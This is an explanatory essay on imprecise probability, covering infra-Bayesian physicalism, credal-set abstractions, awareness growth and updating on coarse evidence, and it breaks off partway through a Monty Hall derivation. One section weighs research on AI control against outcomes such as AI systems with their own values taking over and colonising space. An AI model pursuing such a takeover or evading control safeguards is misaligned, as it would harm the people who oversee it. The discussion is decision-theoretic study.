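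In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel use another variant for agents that minimise their worst expected loss. Each set consists of contributions, which are measures whose total may be less than 1. If a contribution is in the set, so is every smaller one. Agents push these sets forward and pull them back as they do credal sets, with contributions in place of probability measures.

Because totals can fall below 1, these sets can represent partial conflict. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* defines "and" as the intersection of two sets. The advisers Ruth and Ben both gave colourless 0.3, but Ruth gave the other 0.7 to red and Ben gave it to blue, so their credal sets had an empty intersection. As sets of contributions, their intersection contains every contribution that puts at most 0.3 on colourless and 0 on red and blue. The largest total is 0.3, and the 0.7 missing from 1 measures the disagreement.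 If the agent merges red and blue first, the largest total is 1 and the conflict disappears, as before. However, intersections and pullbacks of these sets are not always continuous, so a slight change in one hypothesis can cause a jump in the result.

### What the guarantee promises

In Appel and Kosoy's setting, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, sees an outcome and receives a reward. A hypothesis assigns each action a credal set of outcome distributions. An environment satisfies the hypothesis if the distribution it produces lies in the set for the chosen action, whatever has happened before. Within those limits, the environment may change over time or react to the agent's past behaviour. For instance, a household robot could use fixed probabilities for how objects move and sets of probabilities for how people respond to it.

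The value *V* of a hypothesis is the highest lower expectation that any action has under it. The agent's regret after *T* rounds is

*T* × *V* − (expected total reward),

taken in the worst environment that satisfies the hypothesis. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, the average reward eventually reaches at least *V*, or comes as close as one likes. A learner aims to achieve this for every hypothesis in its class, without knowing in advance which are true.

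Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the agent then gets the benefit of the most valuable one. Suppose it faces a new urn each day and can take a ticket on red, a ticket on blue or a sure 0.32. The original credal set has a value of 0.32, and a second hypothesis, that blue always has a probability of at least 0.45, has a value of 0.45. The agent's long-run average will be at least about 0.45 if both are true, but the guarantee falls to 0.32 if only the first is. A vacuous hypothesis is always true, but it guarantees only what the agent could secure without learning anything. Coarse hypotheses are therefore useful only if they keep the regularities that make some actions reliably better than others.

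*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) shows how an agent can learn such hypotheses when each one consists of linear constraints on the average outcome. In the simpler of the paper's two algorithms, the agent starts by assuming that the constraints leave the environment very little freedom. It picks the action with the best worst case under that assumption, repeats it for a block of rounds, and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the set of outcomes it considered possible, it enlarges that set. The agent is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but pessimistic about what the environment will do within it. It may never discover some of the freedom that the true hypothesis allows, but only because that freedom has not reduced its reward.

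With well-chosen blocks, regret after *T* rounds grows roughly as *T*^(2/3). The main algorithm runs in polynomial time and reduces this to roughly √*T*, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its average regret per round would be about 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million.

Such efficiency is hard to get. Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small generalisations of their problem are NP-hard, and Appel and Kosoy's more general algorithm is not computationally efficient. An agent with coarse hypotheses is more likely to have a true one among them, but identifying it may be no easier. This is a serious limitation because the theory is meant for agents with too little computing power to model their world exactly.

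The main alternative is agnostic learning, in which the agent assumes nothing about the environment and tries to do as well as the best policy in some class. This target is more demanding and often impossible to meet. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of decision processes in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Regret against *V* avoids this result because *V* is a lower standard.

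### Objections to worst-case choice

Choosing by the worst case can seem too cautious. Suppose a player suspects that the bits on odd days are slightly more likely to be 1 than 0. Many people in that position would make a small bet on 1 at even odds, but an agent whose credal set allows every probability for those bits will not bet at all.

The usual reply is that the agent should also consider a second hypothesis, such as that the bit on each odd day is 1 with a probability of at least 0.55. A good learner will then try the bet from time to time and stop if it keeps losing. This earns nearly the full profit if the second hypothesis is true and loses little if it is false. The reply works for repeated bets, but not for a single bet that the agent can't learn from.

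Another possible reply is to use a more general infradistribution. With a credal set and utility linear in money, an agent offered one bet at even odds does best to stake either nothing or everything. Suppose instead that the agent has 0.50 and an infradistribution with two members, one certain of 0 with a scale of 3 and one certain of 1 with a scale of 1, both with constants of zero. If it stakes 0.25 on 1, it ends with 0.25 or 0.75, and the value is 0.75 under both members. Any other stake lowers one of the two values, so the agent makes a moderate bet. But it is hard to say what fact about the bits would make 3 the right scale. To adopt a credal set is to claim that the true measure is in it. A general infradistribution gives a lower bound on the agent's pay-off that varies with the true measure, and can look more like an attitude to risk than a belief.

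The agent assumes the worst measure in the set rather than the best because this gives it a guaranteed minimum. If the true measure is in the set, the agent's expected reward is at least the lower expectation, but it may be less than the upper expectation. This justifies worst-case choice for an agent that wants a secure minimum, but is less persuasive for one that would accept a small risk of a bad result in exchange for a much better typical result.

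### Reading an abstraction off a credal set

An abstraction that gives each coarse state a precise probability corresponds to a credal set on the fine space, namely its pullback. Going from a credal set to an abstraction is less obvious, but a natural method is to divide the states into cells whose probabilities do not vary across the measures in the set. In the three-colour urn, every measure gives colourless 0.3 and colourful 0.7, while red and blue vary, so the method recovers the partition {colourful, colourless}. It does not recover the original credal set, because merging red and blue discards the agent's opinion about them. Converting a credal set to an abstraction and back returns the same set only if that set was the pullback of a precise measure.

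A credal set may allow several such partitions. The coarsest has a single cell containing every state, which always has probability 1. The urn has a single finest one, but a credal set on a space with four states may not, so not every credal set has a best abstraction.

Let the states be 1 (red and large), 2 (red and small), 3 (blue and large) and 4 (blue and small). The agent knows that red, {1, 2}, has probability 1/2 and that large, {1, 3}, has probability 1/2. It knows nothing about how colour and size are related. If state 1 has probability *t*, the four probabilities must be

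(*t*, 1/2 − *t*, 1/2 − *t*, *t*),

where *t* can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The partition by colour has precise probabilities, and so does the partition by size. Any partition finer than both must separate all four states, and each of those has a probability that ranges from 0 to 1/2. No three-cell partition works either, because it would have to contain a single state as a cell. The agent therefore has two equally good abstractions, and neither is finer than the other.

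Derr and Williamson (2023) prove in *Systems of Precision* that, in general, the events on which lower and upper probabilities coincide form a pre-Dynkin system. This is a collection of events that contains the empty event, the complement of each member, and the union of any two members that do not overlap. If every measure in a credal set gives *A* the same probability *p*, then every measure gives "not *A*" probability 1 − *p*, and the probabilities of two events that don't overlap add up. Intersections can still be imprecise, as they are here, where "red" and "large" are precise but "red and large" is not. Derr and Williamson use the same collection of events on four states as their smallest example of a pre-Dynkin system that is not an algebra, meaning a collection that also contains all intersections.

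They also prove that every pre-Dynkin system is a union of maximal algebras, which they call blocks. On a finite space, each algebra consists of all unions of the cells of some partition, and a larger algebra has a finer partition, so the blocks correspond to the finest partitions with precise probabilities. A credal set therefore has a single finest abstraction exactly when its precise events are closed under intersection. The four-state example has two blocks, one for colour and one for size.

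Keeping only one of the two abstractions would lose information. If the agent keeps only colour and then pulls back, the probability of large can be anything from 0 to 1. Some gambles that depend on both colour and size also lose their precise expectations. For example, a gamble that pays 1 for red plus 1 for large has an expectation of exactly 1 under every measure in the original set, but the expectation ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 after the agent has kept only colour. Derr and Williamson show that the gambles with precise expectations form a linear space, so the sum of two such gambles also has a precise expectation, even when the probability of the underlying events occurring together is imprecise. To keep all its information, this agent should store both abstractions and use the intersection of their pullbacks, which is the original set.

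Kosoy tells Filan about a similar approach to quantum mechanics, where some pairs of quantities can't be measured together. The hypothesis gives each quantity the distribution that standard quantum theory predicts, but doesn't constrain how the quantities are correlated.

Looking for precise events is also fragile. If the urn might hold anything from 29 to 31 colourless objects, "colourless" no longer has a precise probability, and only the trivial partition may remain. If the agent instead accepts imprecise probabilities for its cells, every partition is allowed, and the agent can no longer use the credal set to choose among them.

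### Translating by asking which computations run

So far, a map has connected the coarse description to the fine one. An agent that switches from describing tables and chairs to describing quantum fields may not have such a map, which again raises de Blanc's question of what its goals then refer to. The agent could require every hypothesis to include a map from its own states to the things the agent values. Kosoy and Appel object that such maps are complicated and make some absurd hypotheses look simple. For example, once a hypothesis contains a definition of paperclips, adding that a constant of physics doubles whenever all the paperclips are red makes the hypothesis only slightly more complicated.

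Infra-Bayesian physicalism defines goals in terms of computations. Each hypothesis has its own space of physical states, but all hypotheses share one list of programs. A hypothesis is a joint belief about what the physical world is like and what each program would output. An agent that wants paperclips chooses a model of physics in which "paperclip" is defined, and wants the world to run programs that simulate that model with many paperclips in it. If it later comes to believe that the world is made of quantum fields, it looks for the same programs running in those fields.

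Kosoy and Appel use a construction called the bridge transform to find out which programs a world runs. Roughly, a world runs a program if the world would look different had the program's output been different. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a screen shows the output with probability 0.8 and stays blank with probability 0.2. The screen's probability distributions for the two outputs overlap by 0.2, so the probability that the world is not running the program is at most 0.2. If the screen looked the same for both outputs, the agent would have no evidence that the program was running.

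The theory needs sets because this comparison requires the agent to be uncertain about the program's output in a way that a single measure can't express. But the sets do not translate the agent's goals from one ontology to another, and an agent with credal sets but no shared list of programs would still have the problem of translating them. Yegreg, who has applied the theory to quantum mechanics, credits the translation to "computationalism" and describes infra-Bayesianism as an ingredient in one way of carrying it out.

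Kosoy and Appel prove that when an agent splits its states to get a finer description consistent with the old one, its information about which programs run can become more precise but never less. They also prove that this information stays the same if the fine details depend on the programs only through the coarse state. For example, adding a coin toss to each state gives the agent no new information about which programs run, but describing a computer's circuits instead of its case might reveal a program that the coarse description left out.

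The theory also ignores some distinctions that people may care about. Kosoy accepts that a physicalist agent can't prefer a real object to a simulation of it. Nor can it distinguish one copy of a computation from eighty copies that receive the same input. She defends this second limit by pointing out that copies are hard to count. If a computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, it is unclear whether it runs one copy of a program or two.

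More troublingly, worst-case choice restricts the goals an agent can have. A finer description might always reveal another program, so the agent can be sure that a program runs but never that it doesn't. In the worst case, any program the agent dislikes is already running, whatever it does. Kosoy and Appel therefore require goals to obey a monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse. Such an agent can't want to prevent a computation that amounts to someone suffering. If it cares only about its own experiences, it must regard death as the worst possible outcome.

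Kosoy and Appel suggest several responses. People may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution did not require it. The formalism may be wrong, but the easy fix, keeping only the largest members of each set, breaks the results about finer descriptions. An agent may never be certain that death is the end, which would let it rank death above the worst outcome. Or we could accept the principle and its odd consequences. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year later, Kosoy called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

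## New possibilities that the old categories did not cover

An agent thinks that every object in an urn is red or blue, and gives red a probability of 0.4 and blue 0.6. Then it hears that some objects may be green, a colour it had never considered. The pullback can carry old beliefs over only if each new state belongs to an old one, as it does when an agent splits a state. Green is neither a kind of red nor a kind of blue, so it belongs to no old state and the agent needs another rule.

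In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish refinement, which splits existing possibilities, from expansion, which adds new ones. In their example, a cinema-goer expects a film in French or German that is either a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. If she realises that the language might be easy or difficult, each of the four splits in two. If she instead realises that the film might be a drama, she gains two new possibilities, a French drama and a German drama.

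Before the discovery, the agent is unaware of green, not just unsure about it. *Unawareness and Implicit Belief* (Elliott, 2018) describes unawareness of a proposition as lacking the mental resources to entertain it at all, so an unaware agent can't even suspend judgement. It also doesn't give the proposition probability zero. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) points out that an agent that gave an event probability zero would willingly bet all its wealth against it, but an agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware of its negation.

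### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known rule for awareness growth comes from Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. It requires the agent to keep the ratios between its old probabilities. If green gets probability *d*, the agent's new beliefs are

red: 0.4(1 − *d*), blue: 0.6(1 − *d*), green: *d*.

Ordinary Bayesian conditioning removes states and scales up the others in proportion. Reverse Bayesianism adds states and scales down the others in proportion.

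The ratio rule follows from Karni and Vierø's assumption that a discovery doesn't change how an agent ranks two options that give the same result in all the new states. At the start, the agent values a ticket that pays 3 on red the same as one that pays 2 on blue, because 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2. Neither ticket pays anything on green, so the agent must still value them equally after the discovery. Three times the new probability of red must therefore equal twice the new probability of blue. Karni and Vierø also assume that the agent's attitude to known risks stays the same. Schipper reports that his experiment with Ma did not reject this second assumption, but the experiment only added outcomes to lotteries and did not expose anyone to an idea that might change their outlook.

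Karni and Vierø build their state space from acts and consequences. A state specifies what each available act would lead to, so two acts and two consequences make four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number from four to nine. Discovering a third act instead raises it from four to eight, because each old state splits according to what the new act would do. Karni and Vierø also cover states that the agent could describe but thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without suspecting that the mosquitoes breeding there carried yellow fever. Conditioning can never raise a probability from zero, but the ratio rule lets the agent shift probability to a state once thought impossible, taking it from all the other states in proportion to their probabilities.

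When a category is split, reverse Bayesianism permits exactly the measures in the pullback. The old cells cover every possibility both before and after the split, so keeping the ratios between their probabilities also keeps the probabilities themselves. In one of Schipper's examples, an agent gives a proposition *p* a probability of 2/3 and then becomes aware of another proposition, *q*. It may now give "*p* and *q*" 1/2 and each of the other three combinations 1/6. It could also divide the 2/3 for *p* and the 1/3 for "not *p*" in any other way.

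For an expansion, nothing fixes *d*. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't fix an agent's first prior either. In both cases, a theorist can work out the number from the agent's choices, including its choices among bets on green. This works only if the agent has a settled price for every such bet. An agent that has only just heard of green objects may have no such prices, and can then allow a range of values for *d*. Its beliefs then form a credal set, even though it began with a single measure.

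Suppose *d* can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The probability of red then lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and that of blue between 0.3 and 0.6. For each value of *d*, a gamble has the expected value

(1 − *d*) × (old expected value) + *d* × (pay-off on green),

so its lower expectation is the smaller of the values at the two ends of the range. The set is much narrower than these intervals suggest, because red and blue stay in the ratio 2 to 3 throughout. A gamble that pays 3 on red, −2 on blue and 0 on green has an expectation of exactly 0. If the agent learns that an object is not green, it returns to exactly 0.4 and 0.6. An agent that had a credal set to begin with can scale down each measure in the same way. If it discovers green and yellow together, it also needs a range for how *d* divides between them.

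### Discoveries that change the ratios

Steele and Stefánsson argue that a rational agent may change its old ratios. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner entering their best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would work late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party. This possibility had not occurred to the person, and it makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship.

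Suppose the cinema-goer in the cinema example first gives thriller and comedy a probability of 0.5 each. She then splits these categories because she realises that the language of the film could be easy or difficult. She thinks the owner is simple-minded and so expects easy language, which she associates with thrillers. She now gives easy language a probability of 0.8, and gives thriller 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.4 if it is difficult. Thriller then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64. This is a counterexample to the pullback, which would have kept thriller at 0.5, and to the cautious view of splitting, which assumes that new distinctions don't change beliefs about the old categories.

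One reply is that the cinema-goer was reasoning badly before, because she already thought the owner simple-minded and so should have expected a thriller. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she could not have drawn this conclusion without the idea of language difficulty, which connects the owner to the type of film. Another reply is that the old propositions have changed meaning, so the rule never applied to them. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, and it would mean that the rule seldom applies to real discoveries.

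A more promising reply divides the change into two steps. The agent first becomes aware of the new possibility and keeps its probability ratios, then learns something in the ordinary way. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a formal account in which a change of belief can combine both steps, and reverse Bayesianism describes the cases where the second step is trivial. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing independently motivates the second step, since the cinema-goer receives no evidence beyond the new idea. The reply also makes the rule hard to violate, because one can always attribute a change in the ratios to the second step. It is most useful when there is separate evidence, as when an agent learns that green objects exist by drawing one.

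Economists have also weakened the rule. In Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), a discovery can rule out some of the old states, and the agent then keeps probability ratios only among those that remain. Suppose an agent gives "large and red" a probability of 0.1, "small and red" 0.3 and "blue" 0.6. If the agent discovers that large red objects are impossible, the ratio of small red to blue stays at 1 to 2, but red as a whole falls from two-thirds as likely as blue to half as likely.

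Schipper considers an agent that doubts its prior. It has 90% confidence in a measure that gives *p* probability 1/2 and 10% in one that gives it 2/3, and it acts on the measure it trusts most. When it becomes aware of *q*, it must update each measure, and reverse Bayesianism permits many ways to do so. If the agent divides its 90% equally among ten updates of the first measure, each gets 9%. If it considers only one update of the second, that update gets the full 10%, so the agent acts on it. The agent now gives *p* probability 2/3 instead of 1/2, although every update kept the old ratios. This shift depends on the agent acting on its most trusted measure. If it averaged its measures instead, it would give *p* about 0.517 both before and after, and if it kept both measures in a credal set, its range for *p* would stay the same.

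Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the ratio rule suits discoveries that do not affect how the old possibilities compare with each other. If an agent with a credal set is unsure whether a discovery is relevant in this way, the natural response is to allow a range for the ratio as well. If the share of red among the old colours may be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, and *d* anything from 0 to 0.2, the probability of red runs from 0.24 to 0.5. But no rule determines how wide either range should be.

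### Leaving room for something else

An agent that expects surprises can include a catch-all, a state that covers everything it hasn't thought of. In another of Schipper's examples, an agent gives red 1/2, blue 1/4 and "a new colour" 1/4. When it draws a green object, it divides the last 1/4 into 1/16 and 3/16, one for green and the other for colours still unknown. The probabilities of red and blue don't change. Because the catch-all already covered green, adding green is a split of an existing state rather than an expansion, and the agent can use the pullback.

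The agent still has to give the catch-all a probability. Grant and Quiggin base it on how often the agent's awareness has proved too limited in the past. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model could turn such a record into an interval. If 2 of the last 40 draws produced colours the agent had never considered, the probability that the next draw will also do so lies between 2/42 and 4/42 with *s* = 2, or about 0.05 and 0.10. The model treats a new colour as equally likely at every draw, although new colours usually become rarer as the agent sees more objects.

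The agent must also assign a value to outcomes it can't describe. Karni and Vierø (2014) use an agent's choices to derive a probability of discovering unknown consequences and a utility for those consequences, which the agent can't imagine and which may not exist. Their agent acts as if it had a definite view of the unknown, but the model doesn't show that any particular view is justified.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the catch-all, "none of the above", is well defined, because it is the complement of the listed states within some larger set of possibilities that the agent has no access to. They concede that an agent may well use a catch-all, since people reason with vague propositions all the time, but they deny that rationality requires one.

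### Credal sets that come from limited awareness

Some theorists treat limited awareness as a reason for having imprecise beliefs. *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events* (2013) starts from an agent that refuses to bet for or against an event because it worries about what it could lose on either bet if something unforeseen happened. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.45 to red, 0.45 to blue and 0.1 to something unforeseen. A bet on red at even odds wins 1 on red and loses 1 on blue, and the agent fears that it would also lose 1 if something unforeseen happened. The expected value is then −0.1, as it is for a bet on blue. The agent therefore refuses both bets with a single probability measure, which it could not do if red and blue were the only possibilities.

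The paper proposes that the agent give each unforeseen event the same utility as the foreseen events it most resembles. This amounts to assigning some probability to sets of foreseen states, as belief functions do. If the unforeseen event might resemble either red or blue, its probability of 0.1 goes to the set {red, blue}, and the probability of red then lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

Karni and Vierø describe a model by Asen Kochov in which an agent knows that its picture of the world may be incomplete. Kochov proves that the agent's beliefs form a set of several priors, which it updates as its picture becomes more precise. To see why greater awareness might make beliefs more precise, suppose the objects in the urn come from one of two warehouses, where 30% and 60% of objects are red, and the agent has no concept of a warehouse. If it suspects that something it can't name affects the colour,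 it might allow any probability of red from 0.3 to 0.6. Once it learns about the warehouses and finds out which one supplied the urn, it has a precise probability. An agent that didn't suspect a missing factor would have no reason to use a set, and its precise belief would be overconfident.

### Comparing actions by their effects on the far future

In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni used sets of probabilities to argue that people often cannot compare actions by their total consequences. His argument concerns impartial altruists, who want to do the most good for everyone affected, however far away in space or time. Their awareness of possible futures is limited in two ways. The futures they can name, such as "AI takes over", are so broad that each covers both good and terrible outcomes, and other futures have never occurred to them.

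His construction has five steps:

1. List the hypotheses about the future that the agent is aware of, and add a catch-all for the rest.
2. Describe several more specific versions of each hypothesis, which he calls fine-grainings. For "AI takes over", these might differ in what the AI values.
3. Give each fine-graining a precise value, and form a set of probability distributions over all the fine-grainings for each action.
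4. Calculate each action's expected value under every distribution in the set.
5. Call one action better than another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them, as maximality does.

If the agent had no opinion about how a hypothesis divides into its fine-grainings, step 3 would give the pullback. DiGiovanni allows the agent some opinions about this but thinks they are too weak to settle most comparisons.

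His worked example is research on AI control, which means safeguards that keep an AI system from doing harm even if its goals conflict with those of its developers. He compares doing this research with doing nothing, using a few outcomes that might become permanent. The difference in expected value is the sum, over outcomes, of the change in probability times the value. Two of his sets of estimates are the same except for one number:

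| Outcome | Change in probability | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems with their own values colonise space | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Humans with benevolent values colonise space | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Humans with malevolent values colonise space | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference made by the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

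The research reduces the risk of an AI takeover by the same amount in both columns. It does good overall only if a future run by benevolent humans is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as one run by AI systems. DiGiovanni thinks 0.2 and 2.0 are both reasonable values, so the agent can't say whether the research is better than doing nothing. A small extra benefit of 0.001 would not change this, since one total would still be positive (+0.0068) and the other negative (−0.0112).

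DiGiovanni calls these numbers wild guesses, so the table shows only that the answer depends on them. The case for such wide ranges rests on two further arguments. The first is that people who discover a new consideration should revise their view of the catch-all, which contains the considerations still undiscovered, but to do so they need to know how considerations come to their attention. People notice what interests them and what their friends discuss, so the known considerations may be a biased sample, and nobody knows the direction of the bias. The second is that finer categories don't help enough. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future give 1,024 categories, and each still contains both good and bad scenarios.

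DiGiovanni also cites a historical example from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who imagine people in the Middle Ages trying to benefit the distant future. These people might have spread Christianity by force, and probably would not have thought of supporting science. Greaves and MacAskill, however, don't think that imprecision undermines the case for trying to influence the far future. They doubt, for example, that any reasonable set of probability measures includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per 100 dollars. DiGiovanni thinks this understates how often such work might backfire.

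In 2026 he restated the argument with three premises. The normative premise is that preferring one action on impartial grounds requires some reason to think it has the higher expected value, in a broad sense. The conceptual premise is that if people understand the consequences too coarsely, they should not assign precise expected values or force themselves to make a best guess. The empirical premise is that people understand the total consequences of their actions that coarsely. It follows that impartial altruism gives them no reason to prefer any action to any other, including doing nothing. They may still have other moral reasons, such as honesty or compassion.

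### Replies from 2026

One critic accepts the normative premise but rejects the conceptual one, arguing that people should act on their best guess. People can often judge well without an explicit justification. Mathematicians can often sense that a conjecture is true before anyone can prove it, and geopolitical forecasters make useful, precise predictions without a complete list of what might happen. The critic also rejects the empirical premise's contrast between the far future and everyday life, since people eat sandwiches without being able to list every way that might go wrong. On this view, predictability declines gradually from dice to wars to the distant future, and no point on the scale justifies giving up.

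This is a good reason to treat unawareness as a matter of degree, but DiGiovanni's argument doesn't need a sharp boundary, because intervals can widen gradually until they no longer settle a comparison. Forecasters also find out whether they were right, which nobody can do for effects a million years away.

The same critic thinks that unknown effects cancel out on average. If someone hides two piles of objects and you have weak reasons to think each is heavier, you should expect them to balance. This reasoning treats indecision as indifference, the confusion that De Cooman and Miranda described for coins. DiGiovanni holds that people are undecided about the far future, so a small extra reason would not settle their choice.

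A second critic accepts that expected values are imprecise but argues that actions can still be compared, rejecting the part of the conceptual premise that forbids best guesses. People usually compare actions by asking whether a known reason for one has a comparable reason against it. There is good evidence that some malaria charities save children's lives, and someone can prefer such a charity to an untested one without adding up all the effects of either. Physicists likewise expect the sun to rise without surveying every unknown force that might prevent it.

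The reply works best where the known reasons clearly favour one side. It helps less with AI control, where known reasons support both sides. It also challenges the normative premise by denying that a justified preference must track an overall total. DiGiovanni would ask why a known reason is a guide to the total if unknown effects make up most of it. The critic leaves open whether the mere existence of unknown considerations defeats a known reason or only lowers confidence in it.

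A third critic rejects the normative premise and proposes ignoring unawareness on practical grounds. A gambler can't learn from a series of draws if he gives every sequence equal probability, as with the coin tosses earlier, but he can if he favours simple patterns. Even without evidence for either prior, he may act on the second because it lets him learn. An altruist can likewise adopt a prior that makes decisions possible.

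The critic suggests a prior under which the difference in value between two actions is usually small, about as large as the range of value in a single life. Suppose the prior and the errors are both normally distributed, and the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. The agent multiplies each estimate by 1/(1 + error variance). An estimate of 1 for a malaria charity, with an error variance of 0.25, shrinks only to 0.8. An estimate of 1,000 for an effect on the far future, with an error variance of one million, shrinks to about 0.001. The agent can therefore largely ignore speculative arguments about enormous effects while still responding to good evidence.

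The rule is workable, but it assumes that large effects are rare, which is a substantive claim about the world. It also depends on how the agent divides up its categories, because the critic gives the same small prior variance to each separate mechanism through which an action has effects. If the agent counts the far-future effects as one mechanism, the estimate of 1,000 shrinks to almost nothing. If it counts them as a million independent mechanisms, their total has a prior variance of one million, and the estimate shrinks only to 500.

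## Whether updating and coarse-graining can be done in either order

An agent that receives evidence and merges states can condition its credal set first and then merge, or merge first and then condition the coarse set. Both orders give the same result if the evidence is a union of cells of the coarse partition. Much real evidence is not, and it can be hard to tell whether a given piece is, because the meaning of a report depends on what else the agent might have heard.

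### Evidence that fits the cells

Suppose the agent learns that a coarse event *B* has occurred. In the fine space, this means that the state lies in one of the cells that make up *B*. Let *P* be a fine measure and *P*′ its pushforward. For any coarse event *A*,

*P*(cells of *A* and *B*)/*P*(cells of *B*) = *P*′(*A* and *B*)/*P*′(*B*).

The left side is the result of conditioning and then merging, and the right side is the result of merging and then conditioning. They are equal because *P*′ gives every coarse event the same probability that *P* gives to the union of its cells. This equality holds for each measure in the credal set, so it holds for the whole set.

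Suppose 10 of the urn's 30 colourless objects are clear and 20 are grey, and a friend reports that the object is not grey. In the fine space, red now has probability *p*/0.8 and blue (0.7 − *p*)/0.8, which add up to 0.875. An agent that had already merged red and blue gets 0.7/0.8, also 0.875. An agent that splits categories and learns a coarse event can likewise apply the pullback before or after conditioning, because the pullback restricts only the cell totals.

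The report "not blue" rules out only part of the colourful cell. If the agent conditions on the report before merging its categories, the probability of colourful ends up between 0.4 and about 0.57. If it merges first, the report rules out neither coarse state, so the probability of colourful stays at 0.7, which is precise but outside the correct interval.

The agent can avoid this error by using the pullback to split colourful again before it conditions. Red may then have any probability from 0 to 0.7, and after the agent conditions on "not blue", colourful may also have any probability in that range. This interval is wide, but it contains the correct interval.

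Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026), in *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, give a formula that reaches the same interval without a split. They describe evidence by the states that certainly fit it and the states that certainly don't. The lower probability of a hypothesis is

*P*(states that certainly fit both the hypothesis and the evidence)/[1 − *P*(states that certainly don't fit the evidence)],

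and the upper probability is 1 minus the same ratio for the hypothesis's negation. In the coarse urn, colourless certainly fits "not blue" and no state certainly fails to, so colourful lies between 0 and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

The formula also allows for a vague hypothesis. Suppose a value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A sensor always reads "high" if the value is above 0.6, never if it is between 0.1 and 0.6, and may do so by mistake if it is below 0.1. The critical range certainly includes 0.8 to 0.85 and lies somewhere within 0.7 to 0.95. After a "high" reading, the formula gives a probability between 0.1 and 0.7 that the value is critical. These bounds are safe but not always the tightest possible. In this example, no choice of exact sets gives a probability above 0.25/0.4 = 0.625.

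### What else might the agent have heard?

Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Probability Updating*, describe someone who rolls a fair die and truthfully says that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4}. Suppose the speaker's only other possible report was {3, 4, 5, 6}, and that after a 3 or a 4 the speaker tosses a coin to choose between them. In 6,000 rolls, the speaker says {1, 2, 3, 4} about 3,000 times, and the result is 3 in about 500 of those. The correct probability of a 3 after this report is therefore 1/6, although most people who know some probability would say 1/4.

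The mistake is to condition in a space that leaves out the report. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern call the list of die results the naive space. Their sophisticated space consists of pairs of a result and a report. The naive space is a coarsening of the sophisticated one, and each of its cells contains all the possible pairs with the same result. The event "the speaker said {1, 2, 3, 4}" splits the cells for 3 and 4, just as "not blue" splits "colourful".

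Conditioning in the naive space is correct if the reporting process meets a condition that statisticians call coarsening at random: all the states that fit a given report must be equally likely to produce that report. The die example can't meet this condition. A result of 1 always produces the report {1, 2, 3, 4} and a result of 5 always produces {3, 4, 5, 6}, so 3 and 4 would always have to produce both reports, but each roll produces only one.

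Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is guaranteed to hold only if the possible reports don't overlap. Each state can then produce only one report, so the agent learns only that the state fits the report. If the friend with the urn was answering "Is it blue?", the possible answers don't overlap and the agent can safely condition on "not blue".

Suppose instead that the friend names a colour category that the object doesn't belong to. The friend could say "not blue" or "not colourless" about a red object, and "not blue" or "not red" about a colourless one. Every object fits exactly two of the three reports, and coarsening at random then requires the friend to choose between them with equal probability. If the friend instead says "not blue" about every red object and "not red" about every colourless one, then hearing "not blue" tells the agent that the object is red.

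Overlapping reports cause no trouble if they come from different instruments and the choice of instrument doesn't depend on the state, as when a coin toss decides whether to report an object's colour or its size. But an agent that sees only the reports can't test whether this condition holds, because Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved that any frequencies of reports are compatible with it. Grünwald and Halpern add that making them compatible may require giving probability zero to states the agent thought possible.

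Some evidence doesn't take the form of an event. In an example of van Fraassen's, a lost soldier named Judy Benjamin thinks she is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two in Blue territory and two in Red. Headquarters tells her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the first of its two areas. If she updates by minimising relative entropy, her probability for Blue rises from 0.5 to about 0.53. Any odds other than even would also raise it, although the message doesn't seem to bear on whether she is in Blue or Red.

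### Monty Hall

The best-known coarse observation comes from a game show. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 2 or door 3 to reveal a goat. Suppose he opens door 2. The naive calculation removes door 2 and gives each of the other doors probability 1/2.

Let *q* be the probability that the host opens door 2 when the car is behind door 1. If the car is behind door 3, he has to open door 2. The probability that the contestant's first choice was right is therefore

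(1/3 × *q*)/(1/3 × *q* + 1/3) = *q*/(1 + *q*).

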